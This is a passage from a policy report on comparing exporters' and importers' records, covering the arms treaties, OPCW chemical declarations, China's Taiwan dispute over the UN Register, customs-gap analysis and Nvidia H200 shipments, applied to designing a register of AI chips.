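The percentage of parties that report has fallen because the treaty has gained members faster than it has gained reports. Stohl and Bramlett found that 49 of the 53 parties that reported for 2015 had also reported for 2023. As of October 2025, 23 parties had never filed a required report, and 12 of these were in Africa. Few of the 23 are large arms traders, so less information is missing than the percentages suggest.

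Secrecy may cause the greater loss of public information. Governments withheld 8 percent of the reports for 2015 from the public, 35 percent for 2020 and 30 percent for 2025. Brazil and China are among the states that have only ever reported privately.

Of the 113 reports due for 2024, parties had filed 72 by October 2025, and 50 of these were public. The governments behind 15 of the 50 acknowledged leaving out sensitive information, which left 35 public reports, or 31 percent of those due, with no acknowledged gaps. A comparison also requires reports from both trading partners. If partners' decisions to publish were unrelated, both reports would be public for only about one pair of parties in five. The share may be higher for large transfers, since the governments that trade most are also more practiced at reporting.

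A private report still goes to all the other parties, so their officials could compare reports that outside researchers cannot see. The parties discussed building a searchable database of the public reports but dropped the idea because they could not reach consensus, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Working Group on Transparency and Reporting Chair's Report to CSP11* (2025). The *ATT Monitor* now runs a public dashboard that serves much the same purpose. It includes only numbers of weapons, so a transfer that a government reports only by value contributes no figure.

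### Why governments withhold figures

Some of the best-documented omissions concern exports to Ukraine. At least five governments withheld information about these exports from their public reports on 2024. Belgium listed Sidewinder missiles but not how many. The Netherlands withheld the numbers of F-16 aircraft, air defense systems and heavy machine guns, citing its security regulations. Australia gave the value of the combat drones it sent but not the quantity.

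Withholding these figures is understandable, because a published count of missiles would help Russia estimate how many Ukraine has left. The entries still show that a transfer took place, and an importer's report could supply the number. Poland went further and left its donations to Ukraine out of its report altogether, along with its own imports in some categories. It disclosed these omissions, so readers would not mistake them for an absence of trade.

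Some omissions have weaker justifications. *Transparency and reporting, and use of information* (2026), from Wilton Park, a British forum for policy discussions, lists political sensitivities and administrative burdens alongside national security among the reasons governments report poorly. It suggests persuading governments that reporting benefits them. A government that collects good data on its arms trade has better control over it, and openness helps to put competing exporters on an equal footing.

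Critics of the secrecy don't generally demand full publication. Bales and Mutschler wanted to make public reports mandatory but let governments withhold information on particular transfers if they disclosed the omission and explained it. At the 2016 conference, New Zealand made a similar suggestion for governments that keep their whole report private. The conference did not agree to make public reporting mandatory.

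The critics have the better argument against withholding whole reports, because a national security concern about one shipment of missiles does not justify hiding a year's trade in pistols. Control Arms also pointed out that some parties had included less in their treaty reports than in their returns to the UN Register. A government gains little security by withholding a figure from the treaty's secretariat after giving it to the UN, so carelessness or a different office's habits seem more likely explanations than secrecy.

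### What happens when a secretariat compares both sides

The Chemical Weapons Convention does have officials who look for mismatches. Its 193 member states declare their trade in certain chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's secretariat compares the sender's declaration with the recipient's and takes up any discrepancies with the governments.

The convention divides the chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have very few peaceful uses and include warfare agents such as sarin and some of their ingredients. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry handles many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

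The results differ greatly between schedules. In its latest published figures, for 2023, OPCW (2025) counted 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals. Both governments declared 28 of them, and only the recipient declared the other. For Schedules 2 and 3, governments declared 1,613 transfers between member states, of which 807 were above the quantity that requires a declaration. The secretariat found discrepancies in 567 of those 807 (70 percent), involving 89 countries.

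The chemical declarations are compulsory, almost every country belongs to the convention, and professional staff compare the figures every year. Exporters' and importers' figures still don't match for most of the larger transfers in Schedules 2 and 3, so comparing them evidently isn't enough to make them agree.

The near-perfect record for Schedule 1 is probably due largely to the small number of transfers and to advance notice. Only 17 countries declared any, and both governments must notify the secretariat at least 30 days before a transfer, so they have to settle what is being sent, how much and to whom before it leaves. By contrast, 124 countries traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. Their governments have to gather figures from many companies afterwards, and a company that misunderstands the rules can create a discrepancy without either government knowing.

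As with the UN Register, matching reports are weaker evidence if the two governments agreed on the figures before filing. But advance notice also commits both governments to a figure before delivery, which makes it harder for them to change their account later.

A chip register could resemble either case. The draft superintelligence treaty's requirement of 14 days' notice is close to the Schedule 1 method, which seems manageable for a shipment of 10,000 accelerators to one large data center. If thousands of distributors sold servers a few at a time, the trade would be more like that in bulk chemicals, and a high discrepancy rate would not be surprising.

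The OPCW's annual report gives the number of discrepancies without naming the countries or companies involved. A secretariat can compare confidential figures as easily as public ones, so governments that refuse to publish their chip imports might still agree to submit them in confidence, but outsiders would have to trust the secretariat's work.

The OPCW also inspects facilities rather than relying on declarations alone. It carried out 200 inspections of industrial facilities in 2024, and in 108 of them the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. A register without inspectors would have to settle questions about incomplete declarations by correspondence.

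### Nvidia's licences for China

The distinction between licences and deliveries matters for AI chips. In 2026, the United States authorized far more exports of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful AI accelerator, to Chinese companies than Nvidia is known to have delivered.

President Trump cleared H200 sales to China in December 2025. By mid-July 2026, the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese firms as buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "very few shipments against licenses" and called the quantity trivial.

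Deliveries picked up soon afterward. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the weeks before August 19, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story. Two days later, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the two firms' American licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 chips each.

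| H200s for ByteDance and Tencent together, August 2026 | Chips |
|---|---|
| Authorized by the United States | Up to 200,000 |
| Reported as received | About 20,000 |

An American report of authorized exports could therefore show ten times as many chips as a report of actual exports. If all ten or so approved firms had the same allowance, the authorized total would approach a million, about 50 times the deliveries known in August. If China declared 20,000 imported H200s, its declaration would match the delivery figure but appear to omit most of the chips when compared with the licence figure.

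China's approvals widen the gap because the companies also need Chinese import licences, which Beijing has been granting case by case. An American licence does not oblige China to let the chips in, so the two governments' reports could differ even if both covered authorized transfers.

It may also be unclear where to count a delivered chip. Most of each company's American-licensed allowance must stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* identifies the location as Hong Kong, but describes the city as unable to power the chips. American officials may include Hong Kong when they discuss exports to China, as Kessler did. Mainland customs officers treat Hong Kong as a separate territory and could leave the same chips out of their import figures. A register would need to list the two places separately and state which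 government declares the chips in each.

Nvidia's financial forecasts cannot replace delivery records. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported on August 28, after the first shipments, that Nvidia still expected no data-center revenue from China. In a forecast, a company tells investors what revenue it is prepared to count on, and Nvidia had good reason to be cautious about sales that needed permission from two governments. Anyone who used the forecast as a shipping record would miss the 20,000 chips.

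A chip register could avoid most of this confusion by requiring both figures and linking them. Each licence would have a number, and the exporter's government would report how many chips it had authorized, how many the seller had delivered, and how many the licence still allowed. For one of the two Chinese companies in August, those figures would have been roughly 100,000, 10,000 and 90,000. When a licence expired or the buyer cancelled, the government would close the remaining balance, so that no one could keep explaining missing chips as undelivered.

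The importer would then declare what had arrived, and an analyst would compare that only with the delivery figure. Governments know what they have licensed because they issue the licences, but to report deliveries they would have to require exporters to send back shipping records, or match each licence with customs data.

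## China's suspension of reporting over Taiwan, 1998 to 2007

China filed nothing with the UN Register from 1998 to 2006 because the United States included its weapons deliveries to Taiwan in its returns. The dispute ended after a UN expert group recommended that governments report only transfers between UN member states, which removed the figures for one large arms importer. A chip register with the same rule would leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

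### How the dispute unfolded

China and a 1997 article by Chalmers and Greene both date the first American entries for Taiwan to 1996. Chalmers and Greene's 1999 article implies 1997, perhaps because each return covers the previous year's transfers. In 1997, China protested that the reported transfers were "neither legitimate nor transfers between sovereign States" and asked the UN to delete such entries from future reports.

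The next American return listed 30 tanks, 60 F-16 fighters, nine attack helicopters and 248 missiles delivered to Taiwan in 1997. The United States listed these deliveries in a footnote, apart from its other exports. The UN published the return as received, with a disclaimer that the names governments used implied no opinion on the legal status of any country or territory.

Neither the footnote nor the disclaimer satisfied China, which filed no return in 1998. That November its delegate, Li Changhe, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the listing violated China's sovereignty and interfered in its internal affairs. Deen (1998) reported in *China pulls out of Arms Register over Taiwan* that China vowed to stay out of the register until the United States dropped Taiwan from its list.

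The standoff lasted until 2006. The American return for 2005, which United Nations (2006) reproduces, is dated June 5, 2006, and still has a note on Taiwan. It lists 52 amphibious vehicles, eight Harpoon anti-ship missiles and 32 SM-2 air-defense missiles, among other items.

A group of governmental experts was reviewing the Register that summer. According to Reaching Critical Will (2006), a disarmament group that monitors UN meetings, the experts had recommended by August 23 limiting the Register to UN members, which excluded Palestine as well as Taiwan. That day, China said at a conference in Geneva that it would resume reporting once "a certain country" stopped registering its arms trade with Taiwan.

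On October 27, China's delegate Cheng Jingye told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the country in question had corrected the practice that year. *First Committee 22nd meeting* (2006) also records China's vote for the annual resolution on the Register, which it had not supported in recent years. The committee adopted the resolution by 141 votes to none, with 23 abstentions, and the General Assembly later endorsed the experts' recommendations.

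Washington's change of position therefore became public between June 5 and October 27. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Trade Dips But Still Brisk in 2006* dates the change to the summer and describes it as an agreement to leave Taiwan out of future returns.

China announced its return to reporting on September 3, 2007, in *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks on China's Participation* (2007). It had missed nine annual reports, covering transfers from 1997 to 2005. In 2009, another expert group reaffirmed all of the 2006 recommendations, according to NTI's *United Nations Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE)*, so the members-only rule remained in place after the bargain that produced it.

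### What each side argued

China considers Taiwan one of its provinces. It therefore regards American arms sales to Taiwan as illegal deliveries to part of its territory, and objects that listing them in a UN document treats the province as a state. China also regards the sales as contrary to a 1982 joint communiqué, in which the United States said it intended to reduce them gradually.

Washington bases the sales on the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, under which the United States will provide Taiwan with the arms it needs to defend itself. Arms Control Association (2012) explains that American governments consider the communiqué a political statement with no legal force, and read the promised reduction as conditional on a military balance between China and Taiwan. The note in the American return for 2005 records only that the transfers took place and includes no position on Taiwan's status.

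Chalmers and Greene made the case for reporting more fully than the American returns did. The Taiwan Strait was one of the most likely places for a war, and the Register was meant to reveal dangerous arms build-ups. According to SIPRI, Taiwan was the world's largest importer of major arms in 1997.

China's legal argument was reasonable, but the UN had not been strict about membership. It had invited Switzerland to report while Switzerland was only an observer, and the Cook Islands and Niue, which are not UN members, filed nil reports for 2005. The underlying dispute was over whether Taiwan is a state, and the members-only rule let everyone avoid that question.

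Chalmers and Greene were clear that China left the Register over Taiwan. Secrecy wasn't its main concern, although it had complained in earlier years that the Register's demands were burdensome and might threaten its security. France's experience supports their account. SIPRI's estimates suggest that France delivered 24 Mirage fighters and three frigates to Taiwan in 1997, which made up 62 percent of French arms exports that year. France left all of them out of its return, and China directed its protest at the one supplier that had reported its deliveries to Taiwan.

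### What the compromise gained and lost

When China resumed reporting, the Register regained a permanent member of the Security Council that was both a significant exporter and a large importer. During the suspension, outsiders could still learn something about China's arms trade from its partners' reports, but they could not check those reports against China's own. Pakistan reported importing eight missiles and launchers from China in 1997, and Ukraine reported sending China 363 air-to-air missiles in 2005.

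In exchange, the Register lost the only official figures it had on weapons reaching Taiwan.

| Year of transfers | Taiwan in the American return |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 30 tanks, 60 combat aircraft, 9 attack helicopters, 248 missiles |
| 1998 | 355 items, the most for any recipient |
| 2005 | 52 armored vehicles, plus missiles and launchers |
| 2006 onward | No entry |

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. 1998 Data for the UN Conventional Arms Register* gives the 1998 figure, which is 13 percent of the 2,700 weapons the United States reported exporting that year. To compare American totals before and after 2006, exports to Taiwan have to be subtracted from the earlier totals. Otherwise, part of any decline will be an effect of the new rule.

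The United States still publishes the value of its arms deliveries. Its government-to-government deliveries to Taiwan came to about $2.75 billion over fiscal years 2007 to 2010, but a dollar total doesn't distinguish fighters from spare parts. The Pentagon also notifies Congress of large proposed sales, naming the weapons and the maximum quantities. Like licence figures, these notices don't show what was delivered.

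The compromise didn't remove any matched pairs of reports from the Register. The UN had never asked Taiwan to file, so there had never been an importer's report to compare with the American entries.

Chalmers and Greene recommended that suppliers leave Taiwan out of the Register if that was necessary to keep China in, which suppliers did seven years later. They wanted suppliers to report those sales to their own legislatures and in smaller information exchanges instead. On the figures for 1997, this looks like a poor bargain, because SIPRI valued China's exports of major arms that year at $170 million, less than 1 percent of the world total of $25.2 billion, while Taiwan was the largest importer. Their advice now looks fairly sound, because China has since become one of the world's largest arms exporters. But how much the Register gained depends on what China reports, and China reports very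 little.

### What China has reported since

China's returns since 2007 give the number of items in each category and the country concerned, but not the types of weapon. In 1997, before the suspension, it identified an import by type for the first time (22 Su-27 fighters from Russia), but it did not identify its exports by type.

The delegate who welcomed the compromise in October 2006 also told the committee that "attempts to enforce a uniform level of transparency are inappropriate", and China has acted on that view.

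An importer's return can therefore contain more information about Chinese exports than China's own returns do. In its return for 2005, Bangladesh named the Chinese anti-ship and air-defense systems it was buying. It also noted that installation of one had not yet begun, which suggests that it was counting contracts as well as deliveries.

China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020 but keeps its reports private. The United States, which perhaps has the most interest of any government in China's arms exports, is not a party to the treaty and so has no right to see those reports.

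A chip register should probably expect something similar from China, meaning totals that do not separate H200s from much weaker chips.

### Why a chip register needs Taiwan

Omitting Taiwan would harm a chip register more than an arms register, because Taiwan is the largest manufacturing exporter of chips but only one of the importers of arms. Other countries' reports of chip imports from Taiwan would have no export reports to be checked against.

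Suppose a server maker in Mexico receives 1,000 accelerators from Taiwan, mounts them in servers and ships them all to the United States. Under a members-only rule, Taiwan files nothing and Mexico does not list the import, but Mexico does list the export. If it began the year with no accelerators, its declared closing stock is:

0 + 0 − 1,000 = −1,000

The register's staff would soon learn to attribute such results to unrecorded deliveries from Taiwan. A government with 5,000 smuggled chips could then give the same explanation, and no exporter's report would contradict it. A government could also hide chips by claiming to have sent them to Taiwan for repair. The register would not cover data centers in Taiwan.

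New factories outside Taiwan will help only gradually. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most advanced AI chips, produces some in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan.

A useful chip register needs figures from both China and Taiwan, and the arms compromise obtained China's by giving up Taiwan's. Excluding China to keep Taiwan would be no better, because China is one of the states whose declarations others would most want to check. Beijing could not report on Taiwan's behalf either, since it does not control the factories or their records.

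### Possible ways to include Taiwan

TSMC could report directly to the register's staff how many accelerators it had made, for which customers, and where it had sent them, without raising the question of Taiwan's sovereignty. But international bodies usually get company data through governments, as the OPCW does, so they can question a government when figures disagree. If TSMC's count differed from an importer's, no government bound by the agreement would have to investigate on Taiwan's side. Taiwanese law or TSMC's contracts with its customers would have to require the reports. Foundry records also cover only the early part of a chip's supply chain.

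The register could instead give Taiwan a label that avoids the question of statehood. The World Trade Organization admits customs territories as well as states, and Taiwan joined it in January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", a few weeks after China. APEC, a Pacific economic forum, calls its members "economies" and has included both China and Taiwan since 1991. Taiwan takes part as a "fishing entity" in the body that manages tuna fishing in the western Pacific. A chip register based on customs territories could also list Hong Kong separately, which would help it record the H200s delivered there.

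This approach depends on China's continuing consent. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, under the name "Chinese Taipei", but the invitations stopped after Taiwan elected a government that Beijing distrusted. China may also be less accommodating about strategic technology than about tariffs and fishing. Careful wording was not enough in the UN Register, where China objected to the entries on Taiwan even though they were in a footnote and the UN had disclaimed any view on Taiwan's status.

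Under a third option, the state where a chip was designed would report its manufacture and first shipment. The United States would then report most of the AI chips made in Taiwan, because Nvidia, AMD and Google design theirs in the United States. American officials would rely on the designers' paperwork for goods that may never enter the country. China might also object to an American report of Taiwan's exports, much as it objected to the report of Taiwan's imports. If a Chinese company designed a chip and had it made in Taiwan, China would be the reporting state, so the check would fail where it was badly needed.

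The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards in Taiwan are a precedent for giving the United States a special role. The agency has continued to apply them since Taipei lost its place there in 1971, partly through a three-way agreement with the United States, and its reports refer to "Taiwan, China". The arrangement is the closest parallel to a chip register because it involves checking declarations about sensitive technology, and it has survived more than fifty years of disputes over Taiwan's status. But it dates from when Taipei held China's seat, so China has only had to tolerate an existing system, which is easier than agreeing to a new one.

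The most promising design probably combines these methods. It would list Taiwan as a customs territory, take figures from TSMC and other firms, and have the chip designer's state file a second report unless that state was China. The founders would have to agree on how to label Taiwan before the first reports came in. China and Taiwan joined APEC and the World Trade Organization on terms agreed in advance, but the UN Register had no agreed way to list Taiwan when the first American entries appeared.

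## Comparing customs statistics from both sides of a border

Customs offices on each side of a border keep trade records, largely for tax purposes, and economists have compared these records since the 1960s. They have found that the records often differ widely even without fraud, but that the differences can also reveal fraud.

Governments send their trade figures voluntarily to UN Comtrade, a public UN database. They classify goods by the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of product codes. A six-digit code covers one kind of product, such as revolvers and pistols. For each code, an analyst can compare what country A says it exported to country B in a year with what B says it imported from A:

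gap = ln(exports reported by A) − ln(imports reported by B)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The gap is zero when the figures agree, positive when the exporter reports more, and negative when the importer does. A small gap is roughly the proportional difference between the figures, so 0.05 means A's figure is about 5 percent higher. A gap of 0.69 means A's figure is twice as high.

Large gaps between two countries' customs statistics are normal. In *Tackling Discrepancies in Trade Data*, Bustos, Jackson and colleagues (2025) compared countries' total trade with each other in 2010. Both partners reported trade for about 31 percent of all possible pairs of countries, and in nearly two-thirds of those pairs their totals differed by more than 25 percent. Wezeman, using the same 25 percent allowance, found about the same rate of agreement among governments reporting to the UN Register for 2017.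 The two tests measure different things, but customs offices have trained staff and tax revenue at stake, and that evidently doesn't make their figures agree.

Bustos and colleagues found that large discrepancies had become more common since 1962. *Discrepancies in Trade Statistics in 2003–2024*, which used broad product groups, found that discrepancies shrank until 2019 and then surged.

### Why honest records differ

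Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not. An importer's total should therefore be slightly higher than the exporter's even if both are correct. The two countries can also record goods that leave in December and arrive in January under different years, as happens in the arms registers.

Re-exports, which are goods that a country imports and sends on with little or no change, are the largest source of distortion in merchandise trade statistics, according to the OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026). The paper's example is semiconductors made elsewhere that the United States imports and sends on to Mexico. Under UN guidelines, exporters should record the last known destination and importers should record the country of origin. When both countries follow these guidelines, the United States records an export to Mexico, but Mexico records an import from the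 country that made the chips.

Countries also have different rules about goods that pass through industrial processing zones, and they adopt new versions of the product codes at different times. According to Bustos and colleagues, governments were using five versions at once in 2007.

Some governments keep certain entries confidential to protect a company's business or a military purchase. The value may then appear only in a broader total, leaving no separate entry to compare with the trading partner's record. Other entries are missing without explanation. For example, Australia did not report its 2015 exports of shotgun barrels and some other gun parts, so the Small Arms Survey's *Trade Update 2018* (2018) used importers' figures for them.

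An invented example shows how much these causes can explain. Country A reports exporting $100 million of machinery to country B in 2025, and B reports importing $60 million from A. Reconciliation means working through the two records until every difference is explained or isolated:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| A's reported exports to B | 100.0 |
| Made in country C, so B records them as imports from C | −20.0 |
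| Left A in December 2025 and arrived in January 2026 | −10.0 |
| Left A in December 2024 and arrived in January 2025 | +6.0 |
| Freight and insurance, at 5 percent | +3.8 |
| What B should have recorded | 79.8 |
| What B recorded | 60.0 |
| Still unexplained | 19.8 |

The gap falls from 0.51 to 0.29. Treating the original $40 million difference as smuggling would have overstated the unexplained part by a factor of two. The analyst also needed to know where the goods were made, when they left and what the freight cost, none of which can be worked out from the two published totals.

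Innocent causes can also conceal a real omission. If A exports $100 million of goods and B's importers hide 5 percent of them, $95 million is left to declare. Freight and insurance add 5 percent to that, so B records $99.75 million, almost the same as A.

### Hong Kong's exports and China's imports

It is hard to infer the cause of a gap from its size, so economists look for something that would affect dishonest importers but not honest ones. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used the tax rate. An importer who hides goods from customs saves more when the tax on them is high, but there is little reason to expect shipping delays or clerical errors to increase with the tax.

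They compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China in 1998 with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. China kept one tariff schedule throughout that year, so they could match each product with a single tax rate, the sum of its tariff and value-added tax. They dropped products with missing figures or mixed tax rates, and products that Hong Kong almost entirely re-exported from elsewhere. This left 1,663 products with tax rates from 13 to 104 percent.

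For each extra percentage point of tax, Hong Kong's export figure rose by about 3 percent relative to China's import figure, so a ten-point difference in tax would raise the ratio by about a third. The average gap would not have revealed this pattern, because it was slightly negative. Fisman and Wei think it was negative because Chinese customs mistook some re-exports for Hong Kong goods, which inflated China's import figures.

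In 1996, China's highest and lowest tax rates on similar kinds of furniture differed by an average of 20 percentage points, and the gap between exporter and importer reports was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed kinds. After China made its furniture taxes uniform in 1997, the 64 percent difference shrank to about 3 percent. Tax rates also had no effect on the gap for products fully exempt from tariffs, as one would expect if the cause was evasion.

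Importers can evade tax by declaring a lower price, fewer items or a different product. In 1998, for example, China taxed one type of milling machine at 26.7 percent if it was numerically controlled and 35 percent if it was not, so an importer could save money by falsely declaring a machine as numerically controlled.

To detect this relabeling, Fisman and Wei added to their analysis the average tax on similar products, meaning those whose codes share the first four digits. If importers relabel goods, a product's gap should be larger when similar products are taxed less. They tested this on values and quantities for 981 products. The last row of the table is the sum of the first two.

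| Tax increase of one percentage point | Change in value gap | Change in quantity gap |
|---|---|---|
| On the product itself | +8.32% | +8.37% |
| On similar products | −4.65% | −7.93% |
| On all of them | +3.67% | +0.44% |

Relabeling moves items from one code to another, so it should have little effect on the total quantity. Consistent with this, the quantity gap barely changes in the last row. The value gap still grows, which suggests that importers also declared prices that were too low. Fisman and Wei considered the evidence for relabeling stronger than the evidence for undervaluation. After accounting for relabeling, they found no sign that importers under-reported total quantities.

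The same method could hide AI accelerators. If an importer declares them as ordinary computer parts, customs records them under a different code, and a comparison of total electronics trade may show nothing missing.

Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005) found in *Offshoring Tariff Evasion* that the share of goods reaching China through Hong Kong, rather than directly, rose with the Chinese tariff. The route offered no legal tax advantage, and they suggest that traders used it because it made evasion easier. This finding qualifies Fisman and Wei's earlier method, which assumed that China's mistakes about re-exports were unrelated to tax rates.

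This probably means that the original estimate was too low. If China mistook more re-exports for Hong Kong goods when taxes were high, its import figures for those products would be inflated and the gaps would look too small. The original study offers some support for this. Fisman and Wei found an effect of 2.8 percent per point of tax across all products, and 4.0 percent when they kept only those for which Hong Kong's own goods made up at least a tenth of its exports to China. These estimates are imprecise, so the difference may be chance. But the later study shows that analysts shouldn't assume that gaps caused by re-exports are unrelated to smuggling, because smugglers can choose their routes.

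### Which side to believe about small arms

Customs data on small arms cover more countries than the UN Register does. More than 150 states reported the value of their small-arms trade to Comtrade for 2019–24, but only 105 have ever reported small arms to the Register (Giezendanner, Costa and colleagues, *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls*, 2026).

The two sources can give quite different pictures of the trade, because Comtrade is most useful for values and the Register counts weapons. Among the five largest exporters by value in 2019–24, the United States ranked first and Brazil fifth. Brazil reported the most weapons to the Register of the five and the United States ranked fourth, although the American count did not include 2024.

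The Norwegian Initiative on Small Arms Transfers (NISAT) and the Geneva-based Small Arms Survey, both research groups, have used exporters' and importers' customs records to estimate the small-arms trade. *Analysing Arms Flows*, the Survey's guide for journalists and researchers, warns that the two sets of records "rarely align", even when both governments are open about their trade.

NISAT wrote a computer program that compared all of a country's reports for a given year and type of weapon with those of its trading partners. A country whose figures usually agreed with its partners' received a high score on NISAT's Reliability Index. When two countries disagreed about a transfer, researchers used the figure from the one with the higher score, whether that was the exporter or the importer. Suppose X reports exporting $10 million of pistols to Y, and Y reports importing $6 million. If X's other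 pistol figures usually match its partners' and Y's do not, the researchers would use $10 million.

UN Comtrade considers import data generally closer to the international guidelines, because customs officers check the origin of goods to apply tariffs, while an exporter may not know the goods' final destination. But tariffs also give importers a reason to lie, as Fisman and Wei's results show. NISAT's method does not require deciding which problem is worse in general.

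The method's weakness is that it measures how well a country's figures agree with its partners' figures, not whether they are accurate. A country that copied its partners' figures, as Iran may have done in the UN Register, would score very well. So would a government that reported 99 deals honestly and concealed one. If its partner on the concealed deal had a lower score, the method would select the false figure over the true one. Bustos and colleagues also score countries for reliability, but they use the scores to calculate a weighted average of the two figures. That is sensible for studying world trade, but if one figure is true and the other false, the average will still be wrong.

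Researchers can also bring in other sources. The Small Arms Survey's *Annexe 1.3 Methodology* (2009) describes an estimate of 2006 firearms exports from 53 countries, based generally on national arms export reports first and Comtrade second. The total was about $1.57 billion, 10 percent more than the total from Comtrade alone. The figure for pistols and revolvers hardly changed, but the one for military firearms rose by 32 percent, so the customs data were less complete for military firearms.

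*Trade Update 2017* (Holtom and Pavesi 2017) estimates Brazil's exports of military firearms from importers' records. These exports jumped from less than $1 million in 2013 to $198 million in 2014, which accounted for about 85 percent of the growth in recorded world trade in such weapons. These figures deserve some caution because the customs code for military firearms also includes other equipment.

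NISAT's funding ran out, and in October 2017 it stopped updating its database of more than a million records. *The Authorized Trade in Small Arms* (Florquin and de Oliveira, 2025) shows both exporters' and importers' figures instead of choosing between them. The last column applies the gap formula to some of its totals.

| Small-arms imports | Reported by exporters | Reported by importers | Gap |
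|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2024 | $9.2 billion | $7.8 billion | 0.17 |
| Mexico, 2019–24 | $363 million | $55 million | 1.89 |
| Brazil, 2019–24 | $295 million | $527 million | −0.58 |

Reported world imports are lower than reported world exports, although they should be slightly higher because import values include freight. Florquin and de Oliveira don't know why, though some countries may have submitted their data late. Brazil reported importing 79 percent more than its partners reported sending it, which is far too much for freight to explain. Latin America's largest importer appears to be Brazil in importers' records but Mexico in exporters' records.

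### From a pattern to a shipment

Separate official data from the Mexican authorities for 2022 and 2023 were fairly close to what the exporters had reported. The government apparently knew about the $308 million of weapons missing from its Comtrade figures, and had reported only a fraction of the imports to Comtrade. The gap showed that Mexico's customs figures were incomplete, but it was not evidence of smuggling.

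Comtrade is poorly suited to finding individual shipments because it adds up a year's trade under each code. If A exports $500 million of goods to B and an importer hides one $5 million shipment, the gap grows by only 1% of the value of the exports, and a small change in freight costs could have the same effect. According to the Small Arms Survey, explaining a particular discrepancy is extremely difficult, if not impossible, without shipping documents and other export paperwork.

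Fisman and Wei could detect evasion because they looked for a pattern across more than a thousand products. Even so, differences in tax explained only about 2 percent of the variation in the gap. One side's figure was often several times the other's for reasons unrelated to tax. Their result is good evidence that importers evaded taxes, but a poor basis for accusing the importer of any particular product. Estimates of the amount of fraud need similar caution. UN Comtrade's *Guidelines on Analyzing and Reducing Bilateral Asymmetry* (2019) note that nobody had thoroughly studied false invoicing while rigorously accounting for the other causes of gaps.

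Like the arms registers, customs statistics miss shipments that neither side records. In August 2016, Egypt intercepted a ship carrying about 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades from North Korea beneath 2,300 tons of iron ore. Holtom and Pavesi report that the cargo was worth several million dollars, but that Comtrade data rarely show North Korea exporting more than $100,000 of small arms in a year. Comparing customs totals could not have revealed the grenades, which inspectors found by searching the ship.

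Small gaps can therefore be ambiguous. *Discrepancies in Trade Statistics in 2003–2024* found smaller discrepancies for countries under sanctions and suggested that stricter customs enforcement had reduced errors. That may be right, but some of the forbidden trade may also have gone unrecorded on both sides.

This problem is more serious for chips than for the goods that Fisman and Wei studied. Hong Kong's exporters had little reason to misreport what they sent, because the Chinese importers owed the tax. Under export controls, a seller of restricted chips may have to lie about the product or its destination to get it out of the country, and the buyer may also have reasons to lie. If the seller falsely names a third country as the destination, there will be no record of an export to the real one, and the importer there can keep the two countries' records consistent by declaring nothing.

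## Customs data on AI accelerators and servers

AI accelerators have no code of their own in the Harmonized System. An accelerator may cross one border as a processor, another as a computer part and a third inside a server, and the code used in each case also covers ordinary computer goods. Customs records can therefore show that a lot of expensive hardware went from Taiwan to Malaysia, but not how many accelerators it contained.

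### How the code changes

| What crosses the border | HS code | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| A packaged processor | 8542.31 | Integrated circuits that work as processors or controllers |
| A processor on a circuit board | 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers |
| A compute tray, server or full rack | 8471.50 | Processing units |
| Some boards and add-on devices | 8471.80 | Other units of computers |

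The evidence is firmest for servers. Importers can ask U.S. Customs and Border Protection how it will classify a product, and the agency publishes its answers. One ruling, *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), concerns the GB300 NVL72, an Nvidia AI server the size of a cabinet. It holds 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, 72 in all. The agency classified the finished rack under tariff subheading 8471.50, which also covers a single tray. Assembling the trays into a rack therefore turns 18 units of 8471.50 into one, while the number of GPUs stays the same.

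A US lawsuit settled the customs code for GPU boards. In autumn 2021 Atlas Power, a cryptocurrency miner, imported Nvidia boards from China whose GPU shared its design with the A100, an AI accelerator. US customs accepted code 8473.30 at the time, but the government later argued in court for 8543.90, which covers parts of miscellaneous electrical machines. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, Judge Wang (2026) chose 8473.30, more than four years after the boards arrived. Customs offices in two countries can easily disagree about a board if one government can take two positions on it. *Information for ruling 600009062*, from the British tax authority HMRC, puts a computer video board in heading 8471. If an exporter used that heading and the importer used 8473, an honestly reported sale would show up as an apparent discrepancy under each heading.

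The code for the bare processor is the least certain. Wove's *Graphics processing units (GPUs)*, a commercial tariff guide, places data-center GPUs in 8542.31. It also places a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory there, although that sounds like a finished card and therefore a computer part. The U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruling *Central processing unit chip* (2000) put a processor package in 8473.30 because the package did not meet the definition of an integrated circuit. Later revisions of the HS widened that definition, so a modern accelerator packaged with its memory probably belongs in 8542.31.

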